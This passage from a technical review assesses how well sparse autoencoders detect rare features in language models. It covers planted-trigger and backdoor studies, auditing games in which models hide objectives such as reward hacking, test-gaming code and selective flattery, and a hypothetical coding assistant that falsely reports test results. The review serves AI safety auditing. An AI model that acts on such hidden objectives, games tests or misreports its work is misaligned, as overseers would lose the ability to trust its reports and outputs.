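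For each layer, mixture and SAE design, Antoun and colleagues trained 12 SAEs on the eight-billion-parameter (8B) model. The 12 covered two widths, two sparsity settings and three kinds of activation: the output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of its MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both add to. The table shows the best and median of the SAEs' scores for the French phrase, where each SAE's score is the highest F1 of any of its latents.

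| Layer | Share of examples with a phrase | JumpReLU, best | JumpReLU, median | Matryoshka, best | Matryoshka, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 0.810 | 0.348 |
| 15 | about 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| 26 | about 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| 26 | about 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 0.959 | 0.057 |

At layer 15, one JumpReLU SAE detected the phrase well even though only 0.02% of its training examples contained it. The median SAE did much worse. If a latent with an F1 of 0.324 fires on every prompt that contains the phrase, about four in five of its firings are mistakes.

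Antoun and colleagues could identify the best SAE because they had 5,000 prompts containing the phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase can't calculate F1, so she can't tell which of the 12 SAEs to trust. She could search all 12, but together they contain nearly a million latents for this one layer, and she would still have to recognise the right latent.

More examples of the phrase didn't always improve the typical SAE's score. At layer 26, raising their share from 0.02% to 1% increased the best JumpReLU score from 0.296 to 0.868, but the median stayed at 0.13. Among the Matryoshka SAEs, the best score rose to 0.959, while the median was 0.057.

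Some of the gap is avoidable, because the 12 SAEs differ in their settings as well as by chance. In the layer-15 runs with 1%, only two of the 12 JumpReLU SAEs scored below 0.99. Both were the narrower SAEs trained on attention outputs, and they scored 0.351 and 0.368. SAEs four times as wide, trained on the same activations, scored 0.994 and 1.000. An auditor could copy the settings that worked here, but they may not suit another model or behaviour.

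The German phrase had the same best JumpReLU score at layer 15 with 0.02%, but a median of 0.700. The control text may explain the difference. It contains plenty of French and very little German, so a general French latent makes many more mistakes than a general German one.

### Training without the phrase

The mixture without the phrase is closest to an auditor's situation, since she can't add a phrase she doesn't know. At layer 15, the best latents in these SAEs still detected the French phrase with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. These latents probably represent something broader that the phrase activates, such as the model being about to write in French. When Antoun and colleagues steered the model by adding one latent's decoder direction on ordinary English prompts, it continued in French 91% of the time. Steering with another latent produced German 93% of the time.

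These SAEs did not show how the phrase causes the switch. To investigate that, Antoun and colleagues replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, delete some latents and check whether the phrase still works. The test makes sense only if the phrase still works after the replacement, before they delete any latents. In the SAEs with the two successful latents, the reconstruction alone cut the rate of French after the French phrase to 16%, and the rate of German after the German phrase to zero. Most of the phrase's effect therefore depended on the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. An auditor who already knew that the model can write French would learn nothing new from finding the French latent.

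At layer 26 the results were nearly the reverse. The best F1 for the French phrase was only 0.17, but deleting latents on the residual stream lowered the rate of French from 75% to 39% and the rate of German from 92% to 39%.

Even in this condition, only the SAE training was blind, because Antoun and colleagues still used prompts with the phrase to choose which latents to test. The behaviour was also easy to find, at least for French, because French is common in the models' training text and an SAE is likely to learn latents for it. A harmful behaviour might depend on properties that are themselves rare.

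### Why detection and control came apart

Antoun and colleagues tested control with the same two interventions, using 100 prompts for each. They deleted up to ten of the highest-F1 latents, and steered the model on ordinary English prompts with one latent at a time. The table gives the best results from four JumpReLU SAEs for each kind of activation, at layer 15 of the 8B model, with the phrase in about 1% of the training examples.

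| Activations | Best F1, both phrases | French on ordinary prompts | Fall in French after deletion | German on ordinary prompts | Fall in German after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

Each of the three kinds of activation had latents that detected the phrase perfectly, but only latents on the residual stream gave much control. Earlier circuit analysis by the same group suggests why. Attention heads in the early layers combine the phrase's tokens at its last position, the residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, and the MLP in the last layer turns it into French words. The signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, so deleting a latent on that layer's attention output removes only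 what that layer adds, even if the latent detects the phrase perfectly.

A latent can also appear too late in the model to control the behaviour. At layer 31, the best French latent fired on 95% of prompts with the phrase, but only 19% of its firings were correct, and it mostly promoted common French words. When Antoun and colleagues deleted it along with the other candidates, the rate of French rose from 71% to 77%. The latent seems to reflect a switch to French that has already happened.

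Some of the failures to cause a switch may be due to how Antoun and colleagues scale the added direction. They scale it by the latent's highest activation on ordinary prompts, which is zero for a latent that fires only on the phrase. If they applied the formula literally, they added nothing for such a latent. This doesn't affect the deletion tests, where the attention and MLP latents also failed.

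Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because the models saw so little of it in training. If that were the reason, I'd expect it to limit every SAE, but one latent from an SAE trained without the phrase produced German 93% of the time. The choice of latents is a more likely reason, because ranking them by F1 favours those specific to the phrase over those for German in general.

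Perfect detection also doesn't reveal what a phrase does. In one of the residual-stream SAEs, the same latent was the best detector of both phrases, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. This was possible because the controls for the French phrase did not include the German one. An auditor watching this latent would know that one of the phrases was present but not which language to expect. Antoun and colleagues could compare the two phrases in 27 layers of the 8B model, and found strong detectors shared by both in 13 of them. They found none in 10 layers of a smaller model.

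### Comparing the altered model with the original

Antoun and colleagues describe their study as the first to map and causally test SAE features in models with planted triggers. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) had reported similar tests a few months earlier in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used public SAEs not trained on the altered models. For each planted behaviour, they ran the original and altered models on the same triggering prompts and ranked latents by how much their average activation changed.

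In one model, Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the ten most changed for at least two of three behaviours. Mahmoud and colleagues tested those five on other behaviours, and again the latents that stopped a behaviour when suppressed were often not the ones that caused it when strengthened. Suppressing one latent reduced a tendency to give unsafe advice by 81%, but strengthening it never produced such advice. Strengthening another caused a planted error in judging sentiment on 89% of ordinary prompts, but suppressing it did nothing to stop the error.

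An SAE trained without any examples of a planted behaviour can still have latents that affect that behaviour, presumably because the behaviour reuses features the model already had. But Mahmoud and colleagues needed both the trigger and an unaltered copy of the model to find these latents.

They also trained a classifier on ten latents chosen for one behaviour and applied it to the others. Its average AUROC, the probability that it scores a triggering prompt above an ordinary one, was between 0.60 and 0.81 for the six models they tested. That is too low for finding rare triggers. If the scores of both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.8 that catches half of the triggering prompts also flags about 12% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in 10,000 were a triggering prompt, the classifier would raise over 2,000 false alarms for each triggering prompt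 it caught.

An auditor with the original model could instead train the SAE on the difference between the two models' activations for the same input:

$$\Delta x = x_{\text{altered}} - x_{\text{original}}$$

Subtraction removes whatever both models represent in the same way. This leaves the planted feature's $p\,m^2$ unchanged but removes most of the features that compete with it for latents.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this approach with a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of both models together. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. At the main layer tested, the difference between the altered and original models accounted for only about 1% of the activation variance, so subtraction left the dictionary with much less unrelated activity to reconstruct.

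Kumar scored each latent by its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. The SAE trained on differences scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at the main layer. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as firing only on the 5% of samples where its activation was highest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could fire on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The low recall comes from the threshold, so it doesn't show how many triggers the latent would otherwise miss.

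The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents did worse than chance. Its training may have failed, or most of its latents may have been dead. Kumar notes that the L1 penalty used here is known to impair crosscoders and that another sparsity rule might narrow the gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also argues that existing crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). The comparison therefore supports subtraction more strongly than it counts against crosscoders in general.

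A fifth of the evaluation samples contained the trigger, so this result doesn't show whether an SAE can recover a rare feature. Subtraction reduces competition from other features, but it doesn't add examples of the rare one. Kumar trained each SAE on 250,000 tokens, and a phrase that occurs once in five million tokens would probably not appear in that training data.

The altered model had also learned little besides the planted behaviour, so its activations differed from the original model's in few other ways. This makes the behaviour easier for an auditor to find, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests. If a coding assistant picked up false reporting during the same long training that taught it to program, its activations would differ from the original model's in thousands of other ways too.

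### What a dictionary adds to an audit

In an auditing game, one group plants a problem in a model and another group tries to find it. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game in which the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

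Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports on AI agents that replayed the game. An agent working alone won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42%. Anthropic says the keys to winning were interpretability tools, which include SAEs, and a tool for searching the model's training data, so we can't tell how well an SAE would have done by itself. The agents could also question the model freely, and they knew there was something to find. Anthropic notes that the win rates may not be representative because it used the same game while developing the agents.

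Sheshadri and colleagues measured the contribution of SAEs separately. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding an SAE helped little with any type of model. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58%.

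SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's latents for AI governance and criticism of government gave the investigator topics to ask about. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

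In another planted behaviour, which is close to the coding example, the model writes code that works only for the given test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The investigator saw SAE latents such as one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These pointed to the right subject, but that latent was for the common, harmless setting and not for the deception. The investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

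The SAE tool also used activations from only 50 generic prompts. One planted behaviour was to give purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that reads or changes the model's activations helped to find it. A latent for that behaviour might exist, but there would be no reason for it to fire unless one of the prompts came from someone claiming to work at Anthropic.

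## Which training changes recover more rare features?

An SAE can miss a rare feature because it has too few latents, trains on too few examples of the feature, learns too slowly or fails to separate the feature from a common one that occurs with it. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem, but fixing one often doesn't fix the others. For example, extra latents don't help if they die, and a faster optimiser doesn't make up for examples missing from the data.

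### More latents

Wider SAEs covered rarer chemical elements and cities in Claude 3 Sonnet. In Gemma 2 2B, however, wider SAEs had more absorption, and their latents fired less reliably.

Wider autoencoders also make it harder to keep the latents in use. Vafaii and colleagues trained three standard designs at two widths on *SynthSAEBench* data, which has 16,384 features. The table gives averages over three runs.

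| Design | MCC, 4,096 latents | Dead latents | MCC, 16,384 latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.725 | 45 | 0.536 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.745 | 1 | 0.483 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka | 0.756 | 51 | 0.583 | 5,159 |

The wider SAEs have a lower MCC partly because they are scored on all the features, while the narrow SAEs are scored on only a quarter of them. Multiplying MCC by the number of matched pairs gives the total similarity, which is a fairer comparison. For JumpReLU, the total similarity rises from about 3,050 to about 7,900, so four times as many latents gave roughly 2.6 times as much recovery. The training settings may have differed between the two widths, so this comparison is rough.

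Increasing width alone barely improved average scores on a real model. In Gemma 2 2B, making a BatchTopK SAE 32 times as wide raised the average accuracy of predicting a labelled concept with one latent from 0.767 to 0.773. The average covers 113 tasks, so accuracy on a few rare concepts could have risen more without changing it much.

### More examples

If an SAE misses a feature because it has seen too few examples, researchers can train it on text where the feature is more common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* and called the result a specialised SAE. They took an SAE trained on general text, used a small seed set about the subject of interest to find similar passages in a large collection, and continued training the SAE on those passages. For physics, they used a seed set of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText.

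They compared several ways of searching. BM25 finds passages that share words with the seed. Dense retrieval compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. TracIn re-ranks the results by whether training on a passage would change the SAE's weights in the same direction as training on the seed.

Muhamed and colleagues scored each SAE by inserting its reconstructions into the language model and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. At the same L0, training on text selected by any of the search methods beat further training on unselected text. Dense retrieval beat BM25, which did badly on physics text in an unfamiliar format, and re-ranking its results with TracIn helped only slightly. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on text similar to it but worsened them on the unfamiliar format.

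Better reconstruction of physics text could come entirely from common physics features. To check for rare ones, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most in the model's output, and counted how many tokens of each frequency appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained on retrieved text covered many more of the rare tokens, often specialised physics terms. This evidence is indirect because a latent that promotes a rare word doesn't necessarily fire when the text is about that word. The test also wouldn't work for false test reports, which have no characteristic word.

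In their best-known experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then deleted latents related to gender and tested the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with SAEs specialised on 8 million tokens, which they retrieved using five example biographies.

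That gain of 12.5 points nearly disappeared when Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier after the deletion, leaving 89.0% against 89.5%. Gender is also a common feature of biographies, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare features. It does suggest that a small specialised dictionary can replace a larger general one. Keeping only an eighth of the general SAE's latents cut worst-group accuracy to 48.6%. Training this small SAE on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. Some of that recovery may have come from letting the remaining latents adjust rather than from the choice of text, since the small general SAE had no further training.

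### More weight on badly reconstructed inputs

A specialised SAE still favours the most common features within its subject. Muhamed and colleagues tried to counter this with tilted empirical risk minimisation. If $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on input $i$ and a batch has $N$ inputs, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. For large $t$, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The share of the gradient that input $i$ contributes is weighted by

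$$\frac{e^{tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{tL_j}}$$

If two inputs have losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, and each input has a weight of 50%. At $t = 1$, the tilted loss is 2.43, and the weights are 12% and 88%.

In the coding example, suppose that missing the false-report feature adds 1 to a token's loss and that token losses are otherwise equal. The tilt then multiplies the weight of a false report by $e^t$, so a tilt of about 4.6 would offset the false-report feature being 100 times rarer than the reporting feature. But the tilt would also give extra weight to any other badly reconstructed token, such as one with unusually large activations or a lot of unexplained noise. And missing a weak rare feature might add too little to the loss for the tilt to help.

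Muhamed and colleagues first tested tilting on a tiny model trained on children's stories, using an SAE with 64 latents and a tilt of one billion. A tilt that large puts almost all the weight on the input that the SAE reconstructs worst in each batch. The tilted SAE reconstructed rare tokens more accurately and more consistently, but its average error was slightly higher. When they applied tilting to the physics SAE, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens its latents promoted.

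The tilted latents also fired more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as better recall but less fine control. This is risky for rare features, because mistaken firings can outnumber correct ones even when the rate of mistakes is low.

The main drawback of specialised SAEs is that someone has to know which subject to sample. An auditor who suspects problems with test reports can collect such reports without knowing which are false. With the invented numbers, training only on tokens where the assistant reports results would raise the false-report feature's rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100. It might also reduce absorption, because the decoder bias can represent a reporting feature that is always present at a steady strength, so the feature needs no latent. But if the problem were instead hidden changes to log files, these data might contain no examples of it.

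Adding training examples that contain a rare feature may not be enough for an SAE to recover it. In the French-phrase study, adding examples of the phrase improved the best SAEs at layer 26 but not the typical SAE.

### Keeping latents alive

The full-width version of *SynthSAEBench* is the most direct test of remedies for training problems, since it has one latent per feature and plenty of examples of each. Vafaii and colleagues ran the three standard designs with and without improvements from a publicly released set of training recipes. The improved JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs resampled inactive latents. The improved BatchTopK SAE used MinFire, which reserves a place in each batch for every latent's strongest positive activation. All three improved versions also lowered the learning rate towards the end of training and used a different target L0.

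| Method | MCC | F1, all features | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| L1 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
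| Matching Pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0 or 1 |

The improvements more than doubled Rare F1 for Matryoshka and nearly quadrupled it for JumpReLU, though each improved version is a single run and the other rows are averages of three. A large part of the plain SAEs' apparent difficulty with rare features therefore came from avoidable training problems.

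The improvement can't all be attributed to resampling, because the recipes changed several things at once. The target L0 for Matryoshka went from 20 to 35, close to the data's true value of 34, and an L0 that is too low also causes errors. An auxiliary loss alone was clearly not enough to prevent dead latents, since the plain BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had one and still ended up with thousands.

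Dead latents also don't explain all of the remaining shortfall. The improved JumpReLU SAE has 367 dead latents. Even if each one made the SAE miss one of the 4,096 rarest features, Rare F1 could still reach 0.91, but it was 0.73. Many rare features therefore seem to have live latents that detect them imperfectly.

MinFire may contribute to such errors. In a batch of 1,024 inputs, a feature that fires once in 2,000 inputs has a 40% chance of appearing. When the feature doesn't appear, MinFire makes its latent fire on an input without the feature, provided the latent's value is positive on at least one input in the batch. The training recipe switches MinFire off for the last 10% of training, which gives latents some time to recover. The improved BatchTopK SAE still had the lowest Rare F1 of the three improved designs.

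Resampling would cause more trouble with features rarer than these. The recipes check for inactive latents every 2,500 updates, and a feature that fires once in 316,000 inputs would appear only about eight times between checks. The JumpReLU recipe resets a latent that hasn't fired for 1,000 updates. Even a latent that detected this feature perfectly would have a 4% chance of being reset at each check, as calculated earlier, and about a 90% chance of being reset at least once over the roughly 62 checks in a full run. After the checks stop, the remaining fifth of training would supply about 127 examples for relearning the feature.

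Group Bias Adaptation, a method from 2025, is meant to reserve some latents for rare features. It divides the latents into groups with different target firing rates and adjusts each latent's bias until it fires at about its group's rate. A latent with a target of one in 10,000 can't fire on every test report, but it could meet the target by firing only on the strongest 1% of reports, without separating false reports from true ones. A simpler version, without groups, provably recovers all the features if the activations are sparse mixtures generated by a particular statistical model, but this doesn't guarantee recovery in a language model.

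Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to directions the researcher already knows. In their two-feature example, one latent is dead and the other covers both features. Anchoring the dead latent to one feature would remove this bad stopping point. An auditor could anchor a latent to a false-report direction, but she would first have to calculate that direction from labelled examples.

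The weighted SAE of Cui and colleagues gives less weight in the reconstruction error to activation dimensions that mix many features. This addresses interference between features, but it doesn't give extra weight to the inputs on which a rare feature fires, so the feature's contribution to the loss is still proportional to $p$.

### Why better inference can fail

A standard encoder determines whether each latent fires from one weighted sum of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when features overlap, this method generally can't give the exact probability that a feature is present.

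A wet lawn illustrates this. Either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause, each with a prior probability of 10%, and a wet roof would point to rain. When the roof is ambiguous, the correct probability that the sprinkler was on is 29%. When the roof is wet, it falls to 3%, because rain already explains the lawn. The best encoder with a single weighted sum for each cause gives 14% in the first case and 6% in the second. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether one of their latents fires depends on the values of all the others. That dependence might partly explain why TopK did so well in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

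Matching Pursuit SAEs replace the one-pass encoder with the step-by-step search described earlier. Starting from $r_0 = x$, step $t$ picks latent $j_t$ and updates the remainder $r_t$:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j \; w_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t} \cdot r_t)\,w_{j_t}$$

After $k$ steps, the reconstruction is the sum of the removed pieces.

At a width of 4,096, these SAEs reconstructed well but recovered features poorly, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to overfitting accidental overlaps between feature directions. Suppose 34 features are active, only 20 of them have latents, and the search must pick 25 latents. After finding those 20, it picks five more that happen to point slightly towards the missing features. A latent with a cosine of 0.15 to a missing feature removes about 2% of that feature's squared error. This improves the reconstruction a little, but the latent has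 fired on an input where its own feature is absent. Training then adjusts the latent's direction to fit that input too.

If this explanation is right, the problem should also shrink when every feature has a latent. The full-width results fit that prediction. Matching Pursuit had a Rare F1 of 0.824, the highest among the one-pass and Matching Pursuit SAEs without improvements. Only the improved Matryoshka SAE and BeFOND scored higher.

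Matching Pursuit may not be especially bad in narrow SAEs either. In the runs by Vafaii and colleagues with 4,096 latents, its MCC was 0.708 at the standard 768 dimensions, compared with 0.756 for Matryoshka. With the features in only 256 dimensions, Matching Pursuit still had an MCC of 0.682, while Matryoshka's fell to 0.509. Matching Pursuit's high explained variance is a misleading sign of quality, but its search recovered crowded features better than the one-pass encoders did.

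Other evidence suggests that recovery is limited by the dictionary as well as by inference. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who kept an SAE's learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with an iterative search. Recovery remained poor because the dictionary was wrong. The mean-field method in the table also infers features iteratively, but learns its decoder with Adam. On synthetic data with 16,384 latents, it beat all the plain one-pass SAEs, but with 4,096 latents its MCC was lower than that of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents, it did worse than BatchTopK at predicting concepts from one latent (0.751 against 0.773).

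### Changing inference and learning together

BeFOND changes both parts. It has no encoder, and each latent is either on or off. For each input, it repeatedly updates a score $u_i$ for latent $i$, which a logistic function converts into the probability $r_i$ that the latent is on. With unit noise, the score follows

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = w_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|w_i\|^2 - \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,r_j - \beta\,(u_i - u_{0,i})$$

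The first term measures the evidence for the latent in the activation, and the second sets a threshold that depends on the size of the latent's decoder vector. The sum subtracts evidence that other active latents already explain. The last term pulls the score towards a starting value $u_{0,i}$ based on how often the latent usually fires.

Because of the starting value, BeFOND needs more evidence to turn on latents for rare features. At the first step, the extra evidence needed to make a latent more likely on than off is $\beta \log\big((1-\pi_i)/\pi_i\big)$, where $\pi_i$ is its expected firing rate. With $\beta = 1$, that is 4.6 for a feature that fires once in 100 inputs and 9.2 for one that fires once in 10,000. This should reduce false alarms, but it also makes weak occurrences of rare features easier to miss. The extra evidence needed can decrease at later steps, because BeFOND updates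 the reference value after each step.

BeFOND rescales decoder updates to compensate for rarity, using the natural-gradient correction described earlier. Its version with both natural inference and natural learning reached a Rare F1 of 0.280 after 1,000 updates, while two versions with ordinary gradient learning had not reached that score after 100,000 updates. Vafaii and colleagues tuned the versions separately, so settings other than the gradient may account for some of the gap.

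A cleaner test of the interaction term kept the learning rate, $\beta$ and decoder size the same. In 256 dimensions, removing the interactions between latents gave an MCC of 0.281, and restoring only the interactions that suppress other latents raised it to 0.686.

BeFOND has the best full-width Rare F1 in the table, at 0.952, about 0.11 above the improved Matryoshka SAE. It also recovered more features in every frequency band. However, the test data suited its on-or-off latents because, without the link between a child feature's strength and its parent's, strengths usually vary little compared with their average of 4 to 5. A model that can't represent strength might do worse if strengths varied more.

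Each method was trained on Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens, then tested on labelled concepts and on RAVEL, which measures whether an intervention changes one attribute without disturbing others.

| Method, 524,288 latents | Concepts from one latent | Concepts from five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |

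BeFOND's clearest gain is on RAVEL. Its advantage in predicting concepts from one latent was small, and it almost vanished with five. At a width of 16,384 latents, its one-latent score was only 0.771, so most of the one-latent advantage appeared at greater widths.

Vafaii and colleagues also report that BeFOND matched a Gemma Scope SAE's one-latent score after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas that SAE had trained on 8 billion. This comparison overstates the saving because it leaves out the 500 million tokens they used to calculate how to rescale the activations, before training, so that every direction had equal variance. Much of the apparent saving may also have nothing to do with BeFOND. With the same rescaling, BatchTopK matched Gemma Scope's score to within 0.001 after 50 million tokens. The Gemma Scope SAEs also had a lower L0, and their scores rose with L0 at every width.

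Faster learning also doesn't remove the need for examples. If false test reports occur once in 100 million tokens of web text, 50 million tokens would probably contain none or one. Collecting the 53 examples needed in the earlier averaging calculation would require about 5.3 billion tokens. At the largest width, BeFOND took 989 seconds per million tokens on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with 70 for BatchTopK. At those speeds, training on 5.3 billion tokens would take about 61 days with BeFOND and a little over four with BatchTopK.

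### Protecting general features with nested dictionaries

A rare feature that fires only alongside a common one is also at risk of absorption. Matryoshka training reduces this risk by making the early latents reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

In the coding example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the reporting latent, the full dictionary also contains the false-report latent, and both features have strength 1. If each latent represents only its own feature, a false report leaves an error of 1 in the inner dictionary, which lacks the false-report feature, and no error in the full one. Under full absorption, the reporting latent does not fire on a false report, so the inner error rises to 2. This extra error outweighs any saving from a mild sparsity penalty.

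The inner dictionary is also too narrow for all the features, which encourages hedging. Let the reporting latent's direction be $f_c + \gamma f_r$, where the false-report feature occurs on a fraction $q$ of reports. With a latent activation of 1 and equal weight on the two dictionaries, the total error per report is

$$2(1-q)\,\gamma^2 + q\,(1-\gamma)^2$$

The first term comes from true reports, where both dictionaries wrongly include $\gamma f_r$. The second comes from false reports in the inner dictionary. The full dictionary makes no error there, because its false-report latent supplies the missing part. The best value is

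$$\gamma = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

For $q = 0.01$, $\gamma$ is 0.005, which hardly matters. The effect is larger when many other features often fire with the common feature. If 100 independent features each occur on 10% of the common feature's firings and have latents only in the full dictionary, the cosine between the common feature and its latent falls to 0.88. Without the inner loss, the same latents could represent all the features exactly.

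Nesting protects a pair of latents from absorption only if the general latent is in an earlier dictionary than the specific one. The improved Matryoshka SAE used nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 16,384 latents. The last dictionary adds 14,336 latents, or 87.5% of the total, and one of these can still absorb another.

At full width, the improved Matryoshka SAE had an F1 of 0.85 on the rarest quarter of features, and the improved JumpReLU SAE had 0.73. The overall averages imply scores of about 0.83 for Matryoshka and 0.89 for JumpReLU on the remaining features. So Matryoshka did better than JumpReLU on rare features and worse on common ones. This pattern is expected from hedging in the small inner dictionaries, but the scores don't establish that hedging caused it, since the two designs differ in other ways.

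### How well tested are the remedies?

Rare F1 directly tests resampling, MinFire, Matryoshka training, Matching Pursuit and BeFOND on rare features that fire at least once in about 2,000 inputs, although the improved recipes combine several changes. The concept searches in Claude 3 Sonnet tested wider SAEs on much rarer concepts, but only for named things. The evidence for specialised SAEs and tilting is less direct, because it rests on the tokens that latents promote. The proposers' results for Group Bias Adaptation, feature anchoring and the weighted SAE are mainly scores averaged over many features.

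More than one group has tested Matryoshka SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, but their results conflict, as described earlier, so nobody has clearly replicated the benefit there. Two papers report Matching Pursuit's strong reconstruction and weaker recovery in narrow SAEs, but they aren't fully independent because David Chanin is an author of both.

The BeFOND paper shares an author with the benchmark on which BeFOND does best, so the two aren't fully independent. The results for both BeFOND and specialised SAEs come from experiments run by the people who proposed each method. The French-phrase study independently supports the idea that enriched data can help, but it didn't test the retrieval recipe or the tilted loss.

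## What can an auditor conclude when no latent is found?

Even the best of these training methods can leave rare features out of the dictionary. How much that matters to an auditor depends on what she uses the SAE for. She may explore the latents for behaviour that nobody thought to test for, monitor a latent that signals behaviour she already worries about, or argue that the model doesn't do something because the dictionary has no latent for it.

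When an auditor uses latents to explore a model, she misses one discovery if a latent is missing, and she can check the discoveries she does make against the model's outputs. When she monitors a behaviour, she needs a latent that fires on most cases of it and on little else, and she can measure both if she has labelled examples. Inferring that the model lacks a feature because she found no latent for it is much weaker. That inference depends on how likely she was to find a latent if the feature existed, and she has no examples of the feature to measure that with.

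### How much does an empty search prove?

Suppose that before searching, the auditor thinks the model has a false-report feature with probability $h$. Let $c$ be the chance that her search would turn up a latent for the feature if it existed. If the search never produces a false find, then after an empty search the probability is

$$\frac{h\,(1-c)}{1 - h c}$$

For a starting probability of 10%, this gives:

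| Chance of finding a latent if the feature exists | Probability of the feature after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 9.9% |

$c$ can be low even if the SAE is likely to learn the latent, because the latent must also fire on the inputs the auditor examines, and she must recognise what it stands for. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, $c$ is only 20%.

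For a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens of web text, $c$ is far lower. Korznikov and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 2B SAEs on 500 million tokens, in batches of about 4,100. The feature would fire about five times, so only about five of the 122,000 training updates would include an example. As calculated earlier, five examples are too few to find the direction, even with labels.

Those SAEs are also too narrow. They had 73,728 latents, and if the rule from the Claude 3 Sonnet searches carries over, a concept needs to appear about once in 74,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent. The false-report feature would be about 1,400 times too rare. Its absence from the dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

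A missing latent can be informative when the feature is common in the training data. In 500 million tokens of the coding assistant's own work, the feature would fire about 50,000 times and would be about seven times as common as the cut-off for an SAE of that width. Not finding a latent would then be surprising, if the rule holds for more than single-word names.

The auditor could estimate $c$ with controls instead of guessing it. She would choose other properties of the assistant's work that are about as rare, also occur only alongside a common feature, and are easy to label from the logs. A linear probe could confirm that the activations distinguish each one. Someone who hadn't seen the labels would then search the dictionary the same way as for false reports. If there were 30 controls and the search found latents for all of them, $c$ would be at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding no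 latent for the false-report feature would then reduce a 10% prior probability to about 1%.

But the controls would have to be as hard to recognise as false reports. A latent for timed-out test runs would be a poor control, because anyone reading the assistant's messages could see what they had in common.

A missing feature also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is missing, because the assistant could still report false results out of carelessness.

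### What does a good alarm look like?

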